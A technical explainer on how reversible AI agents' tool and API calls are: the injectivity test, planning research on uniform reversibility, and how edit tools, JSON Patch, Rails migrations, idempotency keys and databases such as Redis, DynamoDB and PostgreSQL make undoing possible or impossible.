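# Which API and tool operations can be undone from their arguments, and which cannot

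## What it takes to undo a call from its arguments

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. It reads files, updates database rows, books meetings and sends mail through tool calls. A tool call is a request to a program or service, made of an operation name and its arguments. The service carries out the request and returns a response. When a call turns out to be a mistake, the agent or the person supervising it has to find a way to undo it.

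Whether an agent can undo a call depends more on what information it has than on how drastic the call looks. Undoing a call means making a second call, which needs its own arguments. Sometimes the agent can copy them from the original call, but sometimes it needs a value that appears only in the service's response or one that the original call overwrote. Researchers in database systems and automated planning (the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions leading from one situation to another) worked out much of the theory before language-model agents existed, and it applies to tool calls with little change.

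### State, arguments, response

Suppose an agent keeps a shop's stock list, which shows 12 mugs. Five more arrive, and the agent calls `add_stock` with the arguments "mug" and 5. The service changes the entry to 17 and returns "OK". The state is everything the system stores that a call can change. Here it is the stock list, which shows 12 mugs before the call and 17 after. The response is whatever the service returns. Here it is "OK", though another service might return the new total or the number of a log entry.

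An inverse is a call, or a short series of calls, that returns the state to exactly what it was before the original call. If the box turns out to hold teapots, the agent calls `remove_stock` with "mug" and 5, which returns the list to 12 mugs without the agent needing to know that number.

Suppose the agent instead calls `set_stock` with the same two arguments. The entry drops from 12 to 5 and the service returns the same "OK". The agent cannot work out the old figure from this, since it could have been 12, 40, or already 5. The agent can undo "add 5 to the counter" by subtracting 5, but undoing "set the counter to 5" requires the previous value, which is not in the call.

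*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coordinating several agents that work on the same live data. It uses the term "blind write" for a call that sets a value, because the new value does not depend on the old one, and "read-modify-write" for a call that adds to a value. Blind writes are common. For example, `kubectl scale` sets how many copies of a program run on a Kubernetes cluster. CoAgent reverses this command by scaling back to the earlier number, which the software has to record before the command runs.

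By definition, an inverse restores the earlier state exactly, but real systems often fall slightly short. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, created a table with an automatically numbered column in the database SQLite and then dropped it, which left behind an empty internal table that SQLite uses for the numbering. To call anything restored, they had to list beforehand what counted as state. For the version-control program Git, they compared the branch tip, the staging area, the working files and any markers of an unfinished merge, and ignored Git's internal logs and timestamps. Any judgment that a call is reversible depends on such a list, even if nobody has written it down.

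Where no exact inverse exists, an agent may still be able to compensate by taking a further action that makes up for the effect without restoring the earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a booking for a fee. The recipient has still read the first email, and the fee has still been paid.

### The injectivity test

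For a fixed tool and fixed arguments, a call behaves as a function *f* that maps each earlier state from which the service would carry it out to the state afterwards. An inverse that depends only on the arguments can exist only if *f* is injective over the possible earlier states, meaning that it never maps two different states to the same result. Adding 5 is injective because different numbers give different results, such as 17 from 12 and 18 from 13. Setting a number to 5 is not injective, since the result is 5 whatever the number was before.

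Suppose a call with the same arguments turns two different states, *s*₁ and *s*₂, into the same state *t*. An inverse *g* written from the arguments is the same in both cases, so it takes *t* to a single state *g*(*t*), which cannot equal both *s*₁ and *s*₂.

Even if the inverse reads the current state after the call, it cannot tell which earlier state was the real one, because it reads *t* in every case. The proof assumes that the inverse starts from *t*, meaning that nobody else has written to the data since the call.

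Whether a call can be undone also depends on which earlier states are possible. In *Limits of commutativity on abstract data types*, a paper from the early 1990s, Malta and Martinez require every operation that a database may have to undo to have a left inverse, a function that returns each earlier state when applied to the later one. They note that even a plain write meets this requirement if its domain is restricted to a single value. An agent that knows a counter stood at 12 can reverse "set to 5" because only one earlier state is possible, but that knowledge doesn't come from the call's arguments.

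Malta and Martinez's treatment of sets (collections in which each item occurs at most once) is closer to what agents meet. They split inserting *x* into two functions, one for sets that lack *x* and gain it, and one for sets that already hold *x* and stay the same. Undoing the first means removing *x*, and undoing the second means doing nothing. An agent that sees only "insert *x*" cannot tell which undo is right, so an insert that accepts duplicates without reporting them cannot be undone from its arguments alone.

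One quick check is whether the call is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect on the state as making it once, so *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*). If *f* were also injective, *f*(*s*) would have to equal *s*, and the call would have changed nothing. So if an idempotent call can change something, and the service accepts the repeat instead of refusing it, the call is not injective and can't be undone from its arguments alone. Lyu and colleagues use idempotence as the observable sign of a blind write, which an agent can safely replay. Engineers value idempotence because it makes retries harmless after a dropped connection.

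The idempotence check works in only one direction, because an operation that isn't idempotent may still be impossible to undo from its arguments. For example, "halve the counter and drop the remainder" is not idempotent, since repeating it keeps lowering the number. But it turns both 12 and 13 into 6, so a caller who sees 6 can't tell which value to restore.

### The service must also offer a way back

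A call can pass the test and still have no inverse among the service's calls. For example, a service might let an agent change a counter only through an "add" call that accepts only positive numbers. Adding 5 is injective, so the agent can work out the previous value, but it has no call that restores it. If the service also had a "set" call, the agent could read the current value of 17, subtract 5 and write 12.

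*Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) gives a similar example with trucks on one-way roads. The action drive(A,B) takes a truck from A to B, so its arguments include the place the truck should return to. If roads lead from B to C and from C to A, then drive(B,C) followed by drive(C,A) reverses the action. If no route leads from B back to A, the action can't be reversed, even with complete information.

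A lack of permission can also prevent an undo. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state, existing authority to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first. An agent has every word of the email it sent, but Lyu and colleagues still count external mail among the few operations that cannot be reversed at all.

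### Uniform reversibility in planning

Planning researchers also drew this distinction. In *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008) studied how an agent that has executed some actions can return to the state just before them. They call a sequence of actions that does this a reverse plan. They point out that finding one differs from ordinary planning because the agent generally does not know the state it has to reach. An agent with a transcript of its own calls but no copy of the earlier data is in the same position.

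*Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, Eiter, Erdem and Faber, shows how much undoing an action can depend on what its arguments include. In its example, which uses blocks on a table, the action throw(B,L,L1) throws block B from location L towards L1, but the throw is inaccurate and the block may land anywhere. The action carry(B,L) reliably takes B to L from wherever it is. Carrying B to L always reverses the throw, wherever the block lands, because the old location L is one of the throw's arguments.

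The reliable action, carry(B,L), fails the test because its arguments include the destination but not the origin. A block that came from the table and a block that came from the top of another block end up in the same place. The paper also has a variant, carry2(B,L,L1), that takes both the origin and the destination as arguments. If it runs only when B is at L, carrying B back to L reverses it. The two actions make the same physical movement and differ only in their arguments, which the tool's designer chooses.

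A sequence of actions can also be reversible when one of its steps is not. In an example from Eiter and colleagues, an agent throws a block from L1, carries it to L3, throws it again and carries it to L5. The first carry can't be undone on its own because its arguments don't show where the first throw left the block. But a single carry(B1,L1) undoes all four steps, because the starting location is an argument of the first throw. An agent may likewise be able to undo a series of API calls by using the arguments of the whole series, even if one call's arguments aren't enough to undo that call.

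Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) gave the distinction between reversible and uniformly reversible actions its current name in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*. An action is reversible over a set of states if, after it runs in any of them, some sequence of actions (a reverse plan) leads back to that state. The plan may differ from state to state. An action is uniformly reversible if the same reverse plan works for every state in the set. An agent that does not know which state it started from cannot tell which reverse plan to run, so plain reversibility is of little use to it. Uniform reversibility is the planning counterpart of "undoable from the arguments".

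Two actions on a single fact *f* show the difference between the two notions. Let *f* be "this ticket has the label *urgent*". The action "delete *f*" requires *f* to be present and removes it. The action "add *f*" makes *f* present, whether or not it already was.

- Every state in which "delete *f*" can run contains *f*, and the state afterwards is the same without *f*. Running "add *f*" restores it every time, so "delete *f*" is uniformly reversible.
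- "Add *f*" can run whether or not *f* is present, and both cases end with *f* present. If *f* was absent, "delete *f*" leads back; if *f* was there already, the right reverse plan is to do nothing. Each state has a reverse plan, but no single plan serves both, so "add *f*" is not uniformly reversible.

The deletion can be undone from its arguments more reliably than the addition because it has a precondition, a condition the service checks before it carries out a call. "Delete *f*" runs only when *f* is present, so if it succeeds, *f* was there before the call. Also, *f* is a fact, so unlike a file or a database row, it has no contents to lose.

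In recent work on agents, Zhai and colleagues define an action as reversible if some action exactly undoes it, and they list "set flag" and "unset flag" as such a pair. But setting a flag is the same operation as "add *f*" in the example. Unsetting the flag restores the earlier state only if the flag was off before the call, so an agent that didn't check may undo the call incorrectly. Their definition requires an exact inverse to exist but doesn't specify how the agent would know which action to run.

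Chrpa and colleagues give a general criterion for actions whose precondition fixes the old value of everything they change. Such an action has a single reverse plan that works from every state where the action can run if and only if some reverse plan involves nothing outside that precondition. In their truck example, suppose a truck may enter only a free location. The detour from B through C to A then depends on whether C is free, which drive(A,B) does not check or change. No single plan can now reverse the action from every state where it can run, although the action remains uniformly reversible over the states in which C is free.

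This early theory treated each action with its arguments filled in as a separate item. In July 2026, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues extended it in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* to actions with open parameters, which is how tools are defined. In their example, unloading undoes loading for any package, truck and place, as long as all three stay the same. They prove, partly by the collision argument given above, that any reverse plan that works in every state can use only the variables of the original action. Deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete (as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory), or NP-complete if the plan's length must be polynomial.

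### Where the missing information can be found

When the arguments are not enough to undo a call, the agent needs other information to rule out the wrong earlier states. A call can be undone from its response only if no two possible earlier states produce both the same later state and the same response.

When a service assigns the identifier for a new entry, the agent may need the response to know which entry to delete. Suppose the list afterwards holds entries 17 and 18 with identical text. The arguments match both, but a response containing "18" identifies the one the agent created. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that a language model operates, proposes that every service return an "undo context" with its response, containing the information needed to start an undo and any time limit on it. This is a proposal for future interfaces, and the limits on undoing would vary with the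 application. Some services might reverse an action but not refund the payment for it.

The agent's own software can also save the prior value, the data as they stood before the call. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent, OpenDev, that logs each file operation together with the file's earlier content. Its undo command reverses the latest operation by deleting a created file, restoring a deleted one, or putting back the old text of a modified one. The copy has to be made before the call runs. Lyu and colleagues give the example of `DROP DATABASE`, which deletes a whole database, and the contents cannot be rebuilt from the command. Their tools therefore have a preparation step, which in this case saves the database's structure and rows before the deletion.

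Some providers keep earlier versions, so the agent can request the old content without having saved it. If nobody kept a copy of the old content, it is lost.

| Where the information is | Example call | How the agent writes the inverse |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments | Add 5 to a counter | Subtract 5 |
| The response | Create an entry under a server-assigned identifier | Delete the entry whose identifier the response contains |
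| A saved prior value | Edit a file that the agent's software has just copied | Write the copied content back |
| History the provider keeps | Overwrite a page on a service that stores earlier versions | Restore the version from before the overwrite |
| Nowhere | Drop a database that nobody has copied or backed up | It cannot |

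## Calls that can be undone from the arguments alone

An agent can undo `add_stock` and similar calls from its own transcript, without having saved anything beforehand. Most of these undos work only if a certain condition holds. If it doesn't, the undo may still run without an error and leave the wrong data behind.

| Call | Inverse | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Add *n* to a number | Subtract *n* | The arithmetic is exact and reaches no limit |
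| Flip a switch | Flip it again | None |
| Swap the contents of A and B | Swap them again | None |
| Move or rename A to B | Move or rename B to A | Nothing was at B |
| Insert an item at position *i* of a list | Remove the item at position *i* | None |
| Replace one piece of text with another | Replace the new text with the old | The new text then occurs exactly once |
| Change a setting from X to Y | Change it from Y to X | The setting really was X |

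### Swaps and moves

Repeating a swap undoes it. Linux, for instance, has a rename option that exchanges the names of two files in one step, and a second exchange puts both back. Flipping a switch twice also restores its original state.

An agent can undo a move by swapping its two arguments, the origin and the destination. This restores everything if nothing was already at the destination. But the ordinary rename call on Linux and macOS silently replaces any file that already has the new name. If an agent renames `draft.txt` to `report.txt` when a `report.txt` already exists, renaming it back recovers the draft but not the old report.

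O'Keefe's *O(1) reversible tree navigation without cycles* makes the same distinction for a program that moves around a tree of data and edits it. Moving right or down is reversible because only the position changes, and the operation's name shows the old position. Editing is not reversible, because it destroys information. Even an insertion does this in O'Keefe's code. The inserted item is an argument, but the operation also sets a "changed" marker to "yes" whatever its earlier value, and removing the item doesn't recover that value. Business software has many such side fields, such as the time of a record's last update. Whether losing their old values prevents an undo depends on what the user counts as state.

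### Rounding and limits

Adding or subtracting a whole number can be undone exactly, but percentage changes involve rounding. Suppose a shop stores prices in whole cents and rounds halves up. A 10% rise can still be undone exactly, because different prices end up at least 1.1 cents apart before rounding and so never round to the same cent.

The agent can undo a 10% price increase by dividing the new price by 1.1 and rounding to the nearest cent. For example, a price of 5 cents rises to 5.5, which the shop rounds to 6. Dividing 6 by 1.1 gives about 5.45, which rounds back to 5. This works for every price because the shop's rounding changes the amount by at most half a cent, and the division reduces that error to less than half a cent. A 10% cut would not reliably restore the old price, since it would reduce 110 cents to 99 instead of 100.

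A 10% price cut, on the other hand, has no exact inverse when prices are rounded to whole cents. It turns 5 cents into 4.5 and 6 cents into 5.4, which both round to 5, so an agent that later sees a price of 5 cents can't tell which it was. The cut maps every ten consecutive prices to nine, so two of them must end up the same. With this rounding rule, those two are always the prices ending in 5 and 6. The agent can still work out the others. For example, a price that is now 9 cents must have been 10.

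Computers often store decimal fractions in a binary format that also rounds them. In the usual version, adding 0.2 to 0.1 and then subtracting 0.2 gives 0.10000000000000003.

Limits cause collisions too. Many services clamp numbers, replacing a result outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted value. If `remove_stock` stops at zero, removing 5 mugs from a stock of 3 leaves 0, and adding 5 back gives 5, not the original 3. Every starting number from 0 to 5 ends at 0. If the service refuses to remove more than it has, each successful removal can be undone. A counter that wraps around from 999 to 000 is also reversible, because adding the same amount to two different readings never gives the same result.

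### Edits that contain the old text

Coding agents usually change files through an edit tool that takes the old text and the new text as arguments. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* documents the one it provides for its Claude models. The tool's `str_replace` command takes a file path, the text to replace (`old_str`) and the replacement (`new_str`). The old text must match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation. The developer's application performs the edit, and Anthropic tells developers to check for exactly one match. If there is more than one, the application should return an error asking for more context.

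In Anthropic's worked example, Claude adds a missing colon to the end of a loop's first line in `primes.py`. The old text is `for num in range(2, limit + 1)` and the new text is the same line with a colon. To undo the edit, the agent sends the command again with the two texts swapped. The line with the colon occurs once in the file, so the reverse edit matches only that line and restores the original.

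The one-match rule does not guarantee this. It counts matches for the old text before the edit, but the undo depends on how often the new text occurs afterwards. Suppose a settings file has one line with `timeout = 30` and another with `timeout = 60`, and the agent changes the 30 to 60. The file now has two identical lines, and the tool refuses the reverse edit because it finds two matches. Reading the file doesn't show which line changed, because the same edit would have produced the same file if the two lines had been in the opposite order.

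The arguments here don't include the location of the old text. The agent can supply it by quoting more of the file. If the old and new text both include a unique heading above the line, such as `[database]`, the reverse edit matches only one place.

Deletions need this extra context most. An agent deletes text with `str_replace` by leaving the new text empty. Deleting `x` from `xab`, `axb` or `abx` gives `ab` each time, so the arguments show what was removed but not where it was. Including the neighbouring characters in both arguments fixes this too.

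The tool's `insert` command takes the new text and the number of the line to insert it after, so its arguments specify the location. The tool has no command for deleting lines by number, but the agent can read the file and remove the inserted text with a `str_replace` that quotes enough of the surrounding lines to be unique. The `create` command writes a whole file, and its arguments contain no old text.

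A reverse edit can pass the single-match check and still change the wrong text, because Anthropic's sample code counts matches with a Python function that ignores overlaps. If a file contains only `ab`, replacing `b` with `aa` gives `aaa`. This contains `aa` in two overlapping positions, but Python counts one, so the reverse edit replaces the first `aa` with `b` and produces `ba` instead of `ab`. Ordinary code rarely has such overlaps, though runs of blank lines can cause them.

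Some edit tools can also replace every occurrence of a string at once. One whose source code is on Docs.rs, a documentation site for the programming language Rust, has a `replace_all` option that is off by default. Reversing such an edit also changes any copies of the new text that were already in the file. This can easily happen when an agent renames a variable. If it changes every `user` to `account` in a file that already has a variable called `account`, the reverse edit turns both variables into `user`. The agent can guard against this by searching for the new name before it edits.

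Anthropic's text editor tool used to have an undo command, `undo_edit`. According to an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Text editor tool* documentation, the command took only a file path, so it had to rely on a stored record of the last edit. Anthropic removed it in April 2025, in the version for Claude 4. The current documentation advises developers to back up files before Claude edits them.

A diff records where a file changed, so a program can undo the edit without a backup. For each change, the diff lists the line numbers, the removed lines, the added lines and usually a few unchanged lines around them. To undo the edit, the program deletes the added lines and puts back the removed ones. In the replace-all example, the diff records that line 1 changed from `a b` to `b b`, so applying it in reverse restores `a b`.

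The standard `patch` program can apply a diff backwards with the option `-R`. This doesn't work with an older diff format, made for the text editor `ed`, which gives the line numbers to delete but omits the deleted text. An agent whose tool takes diffs that include the deleted text can undo its text edits from the arguments, provided nobody has changed the same lines since.

### Preconditions and fuller arguments

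If a call fails the injectivity test, the agent can sometimes send a stricter version that passes. A precondition can make the call succeed only if whatever it changes has a particular value beforehand, as with deleting the *urgent* label. If the call succeeds, the agent knows what value to restore.

*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) describes a program that searches for ways to undo actions that only make facts true or false. The program starts from a state containing only the facts in the action's precondition, and searches for a sequence of actions that begins with that action and returns to the starting state. It rules out any action that changes a fact outside its precondition. This restriction does not apply to increments and flips, which can be reversed without checking the old value.

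An HTTP PUT request stores a document at an address the client chooses, by default overwriting whatever is there. If the client adds the header `If-None-Match: *`, the service stores the document only when the address is empty and otherwise returns an error. The client can therefore undo a successful call by deleting the document. Linux has a similar option for renaming files, which makes the call fail if another file already has the new name.

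Many services accept JSON Patch for changes inside a document. It is a standard set of edit operations for JSON, the text format in which most web services exchange data. *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Patch* (Bryan and Nottingham, 2013) defines a "remove" operation, which contains only the path of the value to remove, and a "replace" operation, which contains the path and the new value. Neither includes the old value, so the agent can't undo either from its arguments.

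A third operation, "test", compares the value at a path with one the client supplies. If they differ, the whole patch fails and the document stays unchanged, because an HTTP PATCH request takes effect either completely or not at all. If an agent puts a "test" before each "remove" or "replace" and the patch succeeds, the agent's arguments contain the correct old values.

The standard's sample patch shows how operations in a series can supply one another's missing information. It works on the members (named fields) `c`, `d` and `e` of the same object. The agent undoes the patch by running the inverses from the bottom row up.

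| Operation | Inverse | What the inverse depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Test that `c` is "foo" | None needed | |
| Remove `c` | Add `c` with the value "foo" | The value in the test |
| Add `c` with the value ["foo", "bar"] | Remove `c` | The previous step left `c` free |
| Replace `c` with 42 | Replace `c` with ["foo", "bar"] | The value in the previous step |
| Move `c` to `d` | Move `d` to `c` | `d` was free |
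| Copy `d` to `e` | Remove `e` | `e` was free |

The last two conditions are the weak points because, in JSON Patch, adding, moving or copying a value to an existing member replaces it without an error. JSON Patch also has no test for absence, but the agent can test the whole enclosing object. The standard treats two objects as equal only if they have the same members, so a successful test that the object equals `{"c": "foo"}` establishes that `d` and `e` did not exist.

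Adding a value to a list is safer than adding one to an object. Inserting at a numbered position shifts the later items along and overwrites nothing, so removing the item at that position reverses it. Bryan and Nottingham also allow "-" in place of a number, which appends the value to the end. The agent can still undo that, but it has to read the list to find the position to remove.

The test treats numbers as equal if they have the same numerical value, so an agent may restore 1 where the document had 1.0, which is the same state for most purposes.

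The undo can also include a test. After changing "foo" to 42, the agent can send a patch that first tests for 42 and then restores "foo". If someone else has since changed the value, the patch fails and the newer value stays in place. Reversing a `str_replace` gives similar protection, since the tool finds no match if someone has rewritten the new text.

The sample request also has an `If-Match` header with the tag "abc123", so the service applies the patch only if the document's current version has that tag. If each tag belongs to one version, only one earlier state is possible and the call is injective. But the agent can't reconstruct the document from the tag. It usually gets the tag by reading the document, and it can undo the change only if it has kept what it read.

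### Ruby on Rails and computed inverses

Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications, automatically derives the inverses of commands in a migration from their arguments. A migration is a short program that changes a database's structure, or schema. According to the official guide, *Active Record Migrations*, a developer usually writes only the forward commands, in a method called `change`. When someone rolls the migration back, Rails inverts each command and runs the inverses in reverse order.

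The component that does this has a function, `inverse_of`, which takes the name of a command and its arguments. Given "rename table `old` to `new`", it returns "rename table `new` to `old`". Ruby on Rails' *ActiveRecord::Migration::CommandRecorder* lists the 36 commands that it can invert. The main groups are these:

- Commands that add something, such as `create_table`, `add_column` and `add_index`, need no extra arguments. Rails removes what they added.
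- Commands that rename a table, column or index already contain both names.
- Commands that remove something must include its definition. For `remove_column` this means the column's type, for `drop_enum` the list of permitted values, and for `drop_table` a block of code that defines the table.
- Commands that change a setting, such as a column's default value, must include both the old and the new value, labelled `from` and `to`.

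A database needs only the table and column names to delete a column, but `remove_column` also takes the column's type. APIdock's *remove_column* explains that Rails ignores the type when it removes the column and uses it only if it later has to add the column back. The designers thus made the command reversible by including this argument. Ruby on Rails 3.2 could invert only eight commands, and neither `remove_column` nor `drop_table` was among them.

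Unlike JSON Patch, Rails does not compare the supplied definition with the database. According to the Rails 7.2 guide *Active Record Migrations*, developers should supply the original type and options of a removed column. But *ActiveRecord::Migration::CommandRecorder* in Rails 7 checks only that `remove_column` has a third argument. If the developer gives the wrong type or omits the default value, the rollback creates a column that differs from the original. For `drop_table`, Rails accepts even an empty block, and the rollback then creates a table without its original columns.

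Two other inversions depend on an earlier state that Rails does not check. `change_column_null` sets whether a column may hold null values, and Rails inverts it by reversing that setting. If the command forbids nulls in a column that already forbade them, it changes nothing, but rolling it back allows them.

The second case is more dangerous. A developer can tell `create_table` to do nothing if the table already exists, but in the Rails 7 code, the inverse drops the table even then. Rolling back therefore deletes a table that existed before the migration, along with all its rows.

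Rails raises an `IrreversibleMigration` error when it has no rule for inverting a command or when a required argument is missing. It has no rule for `change_column`, for example, whose arguments include the column's new type but not its old one. The developer can instead write both the forward and backward steps. In the guide's example, the forward step changes a price column from whole numbers to text, and the backward step changes it back. Developers can also raise the error themselves to block a rollback. The guide does this for a migration that drops a table, with the explanation that the migration destroys data.

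Yet Rails will reverse `drop_table` if the developer supplies a block. Both treatments make sense because they count different things as state. According to Ruby on Rails, running a migration forwards and then backwards should leave the schema unchanged, but this doesn't include the rows. A table recreated after `drop_table` is empty, and a column added back after `remove_column` has none of its old values. In PostgreSQL, adding the column back can fail if it forbids null values and has no default, because the existing rows would have no value for it.

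Reversing an addition can destroy rows too. If a migration creates a table and the table then collects a week of customer orders, a rollback deletes the orders along with the table. The rollback correctly undoes the migration only if the database hasn't changed since the migration ran.

Another example in the guide changes data directly. Its forward step uses a raw SQL command (SQL is the standard language for querying and changing databases) to set every product's price to "free". The backward step changes every price of "free" to the text "original_price". That text can only be a placeholder, since the forward command contains none of the old prices. Even with a real price in its place, the backward step would give every product the same price, including any that were already free before the forward step.

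## Calls that can be undone only with the server's response

To undo a call that creates an object, an agent has to delete the object, which requires an identifier that the service often chooses. For example, an agent that calls `create_ticket` with a title and a description can't call `delete_ticket` until the service replies with a ticket number.

Other calls identify the right object but don't show what happened to it. For example, "Add Ada to the group" changes nothing if Ada was already a member. Here too, the agent needs the response before it can write the inverse.

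### Server-assigned identifiers

Web services usually create objects through POST, an HTTP request that sends content and leaves the server to decide where to store it. Lyu and colleagues point out that two identical POSTs create two entries. The calls have the same arguments, so only the responses show which call created which entry.

Databases often number new rows in the same way. PostgreSQL's *Returning Data from Modified Rows* gives the example of a users table with a `serial` column, which assigns each new row the next number. The command that adds a user called Joe Cool contains only his first and last names. If the command ends with `RETURNING id`, the database replies with the new row's number, and the agent can undo the insertion by deleting that row. Otherwise the reply contains only a count of the rows added. The agent could then delete every row with the name Joe Cool, but this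 would also delete the rows of any earlier users with the same name.

Deleting the row does not turn back the counter, so the next user's number will be one higher than if the row had never been added. Most people would not consider the counter part of the state.

### When the response never arrives

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) describes a client that sends a POST and times out before receiving a response. The request may never have reached the server, in which case there is nothing to undo. The server may have created the object and sent a reply that got lost. Or the server may still be processing the request, so an agent that looks for the object finds nothing, and the object appears a minute later.

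If the agent sends the request again, it may create a second ticket, and the new response identifies only that one. If it searches for the first ticket by its content, it may find one with the same title that a colleague filed that morning. Comparing lists of tickets from before and after the call doesn't reliably identify the ticket either, because other people may have created tickets in between. The agent can make the search reliable by including a random reference code in the description when it first creates the ticket.

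A service can avoid much of this problem by letting the client choose the identifier. In DynamoDB, a database from Amazon Web Services (AWS), every request to store an item includes the item's key. According to AWS's *PutItem*, the call replaces any existing item with the same key, but a client can add the condition `attribute_not_exists` so that the call succeeds only if the key is free. The agent can then undo the call by deleting the item, and after a timeout it can look up the key to see whether the item exists.

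Even when the agent chooses the identifier, it may not know whether its call created the item. Suppose it repeats the conditional call after a timeout and gets an error because the key is taken. Its first attempt may have succeeded, or someone else may have used the key earlier. A long random key makes the second explanation practically impossible, but if the key is a customer's email address, the agent has to check. DynamoDB can return the existing item with the error if the client requests it, though even an exact match could be another agent's identical entry. Deleting the key too early is also still risky, because the original request may arrive afterwards and create the item.

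An undo can also come too late. Redis' *SET*, the manual page for the Redis database command that stores a value under a key, describes this problem with locks. A client takes a lock by creating a key that expires after a set time, and releases it by deleting the key. If the key expires first and a second client creates the same key, the first client's deletion removes the second client's lock. The manual recommends storing a long random string in the key and deleting the key only if it still contains that string.

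Kubernetes offers similar protection through the unique identifier, or UID, in its response to a create call. The agent can include this UID as a precondition when it deletes the object by name, so the deletion fails if someone has since replaced the object with another of the same name.

### Idempotency keys

If the server insists on choosing the identifier, an idempotency key can help the agent recover a lost response. This is a unique value, preferably a long random one, that the client generates and sends along with its request. The server remembers the keys it has seen, so it can recognize a retry. Stripe, Adyen and other payment companies already use such keys. Jena and colleagues propose a common format and common rules, and their proposal was still a draft in October 2026. Under the draft, the server should respond to a request as follows:

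| What the server receives | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A new key | Process the request normally |
| A repeat after the first request has finished | Reply as for a completed request, without repeating the work |
| A repeat while the first request is still running | Return a conflict error |
| A used key with different content | Return an error and reject the request |

An agent that times out can therefore send the same request with the same key to get the identifier it missed. The draft requires the new reply to be consistent with the completed request, but not to be an exact copy of the first reply, so the agent should check that it includes the identifier.

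Retrying with the same idempotency key does not undo the call, and it creates the object if the first request never reached the server. An agent that times out and no longer wants the object may therefore have to retry, and possibly create the object, to learn which identifier to delete.

Idempotency keys can also expire. In their draft, Jena and colleagues allow servers to delete old keys and ask them to publish their rules for doing so. Once a server has deleted a key, it treats a late retry as a new request and creates a duplicate. They also warn that a client can't assume an unfamiliar server supports idempotency keys.

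If an agent's language model rewrites the call for a retry, it might generate a new key, which would allow a duplicate, or keep the key but reword the ticket's description, which could trigger the error for different content. Retries are safer if the agent's software generates the key, saves it before sending the request and resends exactly the same content.

### Kim and Rinard's inverses

When a call changes existing data, the response can show which of several possible effects it had. In *Verification of semantic commutativity conditions and inverse operations on linked data structures*, Kim and Rinard (2011) provided an inverse for every state-changing operation on a group of common data structures and used software to prove each one correct. The inverses were intended for programs that run operations in parallel before knowing whether they conflict, and then need to undo some of them.

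*Verification of Semantic Commutativity Conditions and Inverse Operations on Linked Data Structures* (Kim, 2011), a master's thesis on the same work, lists the eight inverses. In the table, *r* is the value the original call returned. A map stores one value for each key.

| Data structure | Call | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | `increase(v)` | `increase(-v)` |
| List | `add_at(i, v)` | `remove_at(i)` |
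| List | `remove_at(i)` | `add_at(i, r)` |
| List | `set(i, v)` | `set(i, r)` |
| Set | `add(v)` | `remove(v)` if *r* is true, otherwise nothing |
| Set | `remove(v)` | `add(v)` if *r* is true, otherwise nothing |
| Map | `put(k, v)` | `put(k, r)` if *r* is not null, otherwise `remove(k)` |
| Map | `remove(k)` | `put(k, r)` if *r* is not null, otherwise nothing |

Only the first two inverses can be written from the arguments alone. The other six depend on the return value *r*, so a program that discards it can't use them.

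Suppose an agent adds Ada to a set of group members. `add` returns true if it inserted her and false if she was already there, so to undo the call, the agent should remove her only if the response was true.

Undoing a map's `put` takes more than one bit of information, because the caller may need to restore the old value. Suppose `put("Ada", 12)` assigns Ada to desk 12. If she had desk 7 before, the call returns 7, and the inverse is `put("Ada", 7)`. If she had no desk, the call returns null, and the inverse is `remove("Ada")`.

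This works because Kim's maps don't allow null as a stored value, so a null response always means the key was absent. Java's standard `HashMap` does allow null values, so its `put` returns null both when the key was absent and when it was mapped to null. An agent that applied Kim's inverse in the second case would delete an entry that existed before the call.

To check an inverse, Kim's system generated a short program that runs the operation, then the inverse, and asserts that the contents and size are the same as at the start. A verification tool called Jahob proved this for all eight inverses, covering every starting state in which the operation may run, without any hints from the developer. The proofs cover the contents of the data structure but not its layout in memory. For example, a set stored as a linked list may hold a restored element in a different position, which makes no difference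 when the list is used as a set.

The person or model making a call doesn't have to see the information needed to undo it. *A framework for designing concurrent and recoverable abstract data types* (Malta and Martinez, 2010) gives each data type a public interface for users and a private one for the software that handles recovery. The private operations return whatever the inverse needs, even if the public ones don't. Malta and Martinez conclude that the system generally can't determine the inverse until the original operation has finished.

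Agent software can work the same way. When the model calls a simple `set_price` tool, the software can get the old price from the database, record it in a log and show the model only "OK".

### Databases that return the old value

Several widely used databases offer modern versions of Kim's `put`. In each, the client has to request the old value in the original call.

In Redis, the `SET` command normally returns "OK", but with the `GET` option it returns the old string, or nil if the key did not exist. To undo the command, the agent writes the old string back, or deletes the key if the response was nil. Plain `SET` overwrites a value of any type, even an entire list, but with `GET`, Redis returns an error and leaves the value unchanged if it is not a string.

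By default, `SET` also discards the key's expiry time, which the response doesn't include. If a login session was due to expire in ten minutes, an agent that overwrites it and then restores the old string leaves a session that never expires. The agent can avoid this by adding the `KEEPTTL` option, which preserves the expiry time, to both the original command and the undo.

DynamoDB's `PutItem` can return the whole item it replaced, but only if the client sets `ReturnValues` to `ALL_OLD`, because the default is `NONE`. If the response contains an old item, the agent undoes the call by storing that item again. If it doesn't, the key was free, and the agent deletes the new item. AWS doesn't charge extra for returning the old item, though the larger response adds a small overhead.

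PostgreSQL 18 can return the old contents of rows that it updates or deletes. Version 16 could return deleted rows in full, but only the new contents of updated rows. In version 18, an `UPDATE` that sets every product's price to zero can end with `RETURNING name, old.price, new.price`, which lists each product with both prices. An agent could then restore the individual prices from the response. It should also request each row's unique identifier, since two products may have the same name.

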